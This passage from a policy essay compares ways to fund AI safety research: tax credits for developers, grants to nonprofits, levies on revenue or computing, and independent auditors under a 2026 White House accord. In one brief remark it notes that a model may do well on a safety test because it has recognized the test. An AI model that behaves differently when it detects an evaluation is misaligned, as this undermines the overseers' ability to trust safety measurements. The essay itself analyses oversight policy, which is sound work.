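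| Turning a monitor into a free tool for rival companies | Mainly the public | Seldom |

The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers eight areas, including data privacy, protection against attacks, fairness, and how people and AI work together. Companies that sell to banks and hospitals have to work on privacy and security. Research on how people work with AI could include the design of an ordinary chat window. All of this work may be useful, but a subsidy for work in the table's first row mostly pays the company for something it was already doing.

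Congress could write a narrower list, limited to work such as monitoring agents and detecting deception. A larger share of the money would then go to neglected research. But officials would again be choosing projects, which a tax credit is supposed to avoid, and the list could be out of date within a year or two.

Test results don't solve the problem either. Arbel cites studies that found models' scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with their general capabilities. A company can therefore raise its safety scores by building a more powerful model and present the gain as the result of safety research.

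Suppose that across many models, a ten-point gain in general ability usually comes with an eight-point gain on a safety test. A new model is 20 points more capable than the last one and scores 17 points higher on the safety test. Its greater ability predicts 16 of those 17 points, so a reviewer should credit the company's safety team with about one. The other 16 may be real improvements, since a model that understands instructions better may do less harm by accident, but the company would have made them without a subsidy.

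That adjustment would make benchmarks more useful to a tax official, but they would still miss a lot. Research showing that a promising safeguard doesn't work can be very valuable without raising any score. A model may also do well on a safety test because it has recognized the test. The IRS would need reviewers who understood the research, and most of them would be people the developers or the nonprofits also wanted to hire.

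Arbel replies to this objection that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so a modest subsidy would not tempt them to set up elaborate schemes to divert it, especially if they risked their reputations. But a finance department could relabel research without an elaborate scheme, by describing existing privacy and reliability work as safety research, and this might be legal under a list of eight broad areas. The Chinese companies relabelled about a quarter of their reported research even though they also had plenty of commercial reasons to do real research.

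### The case for paying developers

Developers have the unreleased models, training records and computers that the nonprofits lack, and they employ many of the best researchers. A team inside OpenAI can change how the company trains a model, see what happens and try again the next day. If the change works, the company can use it in its next product without a contract or negotiation.

A credit could also help safety teams win arguments over resources inside their companies. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very powerful AI. Arbel writes that the team got only 1% to 2%. OpenAI used the rest for other work and disbanded the team in less than a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that it had struggled to get computing power.

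Arbel compares tax subsidies for safety research with the orphan drug credit. Drug companies had plenty of money before the credit, but it changed where they spent additional money, and regulators have since approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. A research director deciding where to assign the next team of engineers might respond the same way.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those companies also got exclusive sales at high prices, and the same laws did almost nothing for neglected diseases. Companies that publish a safety method under the American proposal would give up exclusive use of it, so their reward would be the credit plus whatever customers will pay for a safer product.

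Arbel acknowledges that rivals can copy a published method, and suggests patents with compulsory licences at modest royalties. The royalties would give the inventor some income, but would also give rivals a reason to do without the safeguard. Arbel also cites Volvo, which let competitors use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and gained a reputation for safety. Volvo did this without a tax credit, so the example gives more support to the hope that safety can attract customers than to the case for a subsidy.

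Lack of money probably does not limit safety research at the richest developers. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public interest as well as shareholders' profits. Such a company may already do some research that others would do only with a subsidy, so a larger share of its subsidy would pay for work it had already planned.

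Computing power is scarcer. Anthropic told investors that $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter cost significantly more than capacity it had reserved years ahead. A tax credit based on what a developer pays for computing may therefore be too small to matter. Suppose a developer rents computers for $100 million and expects to earn $300 million by using them to train a better product. If it uses them for safety research instead, it gives up the $300 million, and a 25% credit on the rent returns $25 million, or about 8% of what it gave up. This might persuade a research director who was already close to choosing safety research, but most would not change their decision.

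### Spending $500 million two ways

A government with $500 million could spend it on a tax credit for developers or on grants to safety nonprofits. At a rate of 25%, the credit would cover $2 billion of claimed research. If OpenAI spent between 20 and 200 times as much on other research as on safety research in 2025, it spent between about $95 million and $910 million on safety. A 25% credit on that spending would have cost the government between $24 million and $228 million. The credit would therefore use the full $500 million only if several developers claimed it or the definition of safety research were generous.

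The table below uses the formulas from the earlier comparison of tax relief with grants to drug partnerships. Here the genuine share of claims means the share that is really safety research.

Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so the calculation also subtracts money that only raises their pay. The credit is payable in cash, so a developer running at a loss still receives its full value. The numbers in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for AI safety.

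| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25% credit for developers** | | | |
| Elasticity | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Genuine share of claims | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Lost to higher pay | Nothing | 15% | 30% |
| Safety research added | $491 million | $132 million | $17 million |
| **Grants to nonprofits** | | | |
| Overheads | 15% | 20% | 29% |
| Added by partners | 12.5% | 10% | Nothing |
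| Would have happened anyway | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Lost to higher pay | Nothing | 15% | 30% |
| Safety research added | $430 million | $281 million | $124 million |

The credit does slightly better if both sets of assumptions are favourable, and much worse otherwise. Its result is also far more uncertain, because it depends on how companies respond. Appelt and colleagues found almost no response to tax relief among large companies for which research was a core part of the business, and frontier developers are extreme examples.

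Supporters of the credit can fairly reply that the studies measured companies' total research, while a safety credit would cover only a small part of it. A developer could increase its safety work by half just by moving people from other projects, so safety spending could respond more strongly than research as a whole. Some supporters would also welcome such moves because those researchers would stop making models more powerful.

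The next table shows the elasticity at which the credit adds as much research as grants. Higher pay doesn't affect the comparison if it takes the same share of the credit and the grants.

| Genuine share of claims | Against favourable grants | Against middle grants | Against unfavourable grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 1.23 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 3.02 | 1.97 | 0.86 |

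With middle assumptions for everything else, the credit breaks even at an elasticity of about 1.2, which is above the average of about 1 in older surveys of research credits and far above the estimate for large research companies. A tight definition of safety research matters nearly as much as a strong response to the credit. Raising the share of claimed spending that is genuine safety research from 50% to 90% lowers the break-even elasticity against middle grants from almost 2 to 0.9.

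These figures assume that a dollar of research is equally useful wherever it is spent. If developers' better access makes their research more productive, the tax credit could be the better option even if it produces less research. For that to be true in the middle case, a dollar of research at a developer would have to be at least 2.1 times as useful as a dollar at a nonprofit. That is quite possible for work that requires retraining a large unreleased model, but much less likely for a monitor that a nonprofit can develop on a model anyone can download, or for a judgement about whether the developer itself is safe.

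The $500 million is more than 30 times what METR could use for its three programmes in 2026. If a government tried to spend it all on grants in one year, more of it would go into higher pay, and grants would move towards the unfavourable column. Spreading the money over five years and starting new organizations would avoid some of this. A government that had to spend it all by next December might reasonably give part of it to developers, through contracts for specific published research.

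### Credits for outside work and levies on developers

A government could limit the credit to money that a developer pays to independent organizations. This would reverse the bias in the current American credit, which counts only 65% of payments to contractors. It would also make relabelling harder, because the money would have to leave the company and the recipient could report what it did.

The gain in research would be modest. If the genuine share in the middle case rises from 70% to 95%, but the recipient spends 20% of each payment on overheads, $500 million adds about $144 million of research instead of $132 million. However, the work would depend less on the developer's own account of itself.

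The company would still choose whom to pay, and it might pick a group that builds useful tools over one that criticizes it. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, doesn't accept money from AI companies, so the credit could exclude it unless the payments went through a common fund. The fund would need managers whom the companies could not appoint or dismiss.

A levy on revenue doesn't depend on persuading developers to do anything, and loss-making companies would pay it too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion and OpenAI's was reportedly $10 billion. At that rate, the two companies take in about $108 billion a year, and a levy of less than half a percent would raise $500 million. In the middle case above, nonprofits would turn that money into $281 million of additional research. If the levy led the companies to cut $100 million from their own safety budgets, the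 net gain would be $181 million, which is more than the middle estimate for the credit. The $500 million would also come from the companies rather than the government.

The levy could instead fall on computing. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, almost all of it to computing and infrastructure, over roughly the next two decades. One percent of that would average about $450 million a year. Jensen and colleagues' model implies that more expensive computing would make AI safer if safety improves more slowly than performance as spending grows, and less safe if it improves faster. A levy on revenue would not directly change the price of computing.

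Some politicians already want to tax the industry for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centers, and that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund that would receive half the shares of large AI companies. Either could raise far more than $500 million, but the legislature would have many other uses for the money, so a safety levy would need a law reserving its revenue for safety research.

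Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan would fund public safety work with tax benefits taken back from unsafe developers. It would penalize the right companies, but the money would arrive irregularly, and only after someone had shown that a developer was unsafe. The groups best able to show that are among those that would be waiting for the money.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies are about to pay for outside audits without a tax credit. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later,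 so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set.

If each company spent a hypothetical $50 million a year on audits, the auditors would receive $300 million a year. They would need monitors, tests and trained people, and some would probably pay safety nonprofits for them. A government should exclude the audit fees from any tax credit, because the companies have already promised to pay them and most audit work is not research. An auditor can check that a monitor covers all of a company's agents, but someone else usually has to invent a better monitor.

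There may not be enough good auditors yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's published plan for regulation, which also relies on outside assessors. The paper concludes that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, including measurement methods and assessment institutions. Grants could help, since a nonprofit can write a public test before any company has agreed to pay for it.

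An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. With only six customers of equal size, a firm that worked for all of them would lose a sixth of its income if one left, and might lose more if the others took the dismissal as a warning. A company could also ask several auditors how they would approach the work and hire the least demanding one. Consulting contracts make this worse, because an auditor may tolerate a weak safeguard to keep a larger contract with the same company.

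*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private certifiers supervised by the government. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The government could supervise a lenient certifier more closely or withdraw its authorization. The scheme would cost the treasury little, but people harmed by a misused model could not recover damages from its certified developer, so they would bear some of the losses when a developer was certified that should not have been.

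A simpler protection is to separate payment from the choice of auditor. The six companies could pay fixed fees into a common fund, and a public body could assign an auditor to each for, say, three years. An auditor that reported a serious fault would earn the same as one that reported nothing, and the company could not replace it. The accord leaves the hiring to the companies, but the government could ask them to accept assigned auditors when the first contracts come up for renewal. If Congress later introduced a levy, it could pay both the auditors and the nonprofits that develop their tests from the same fund.
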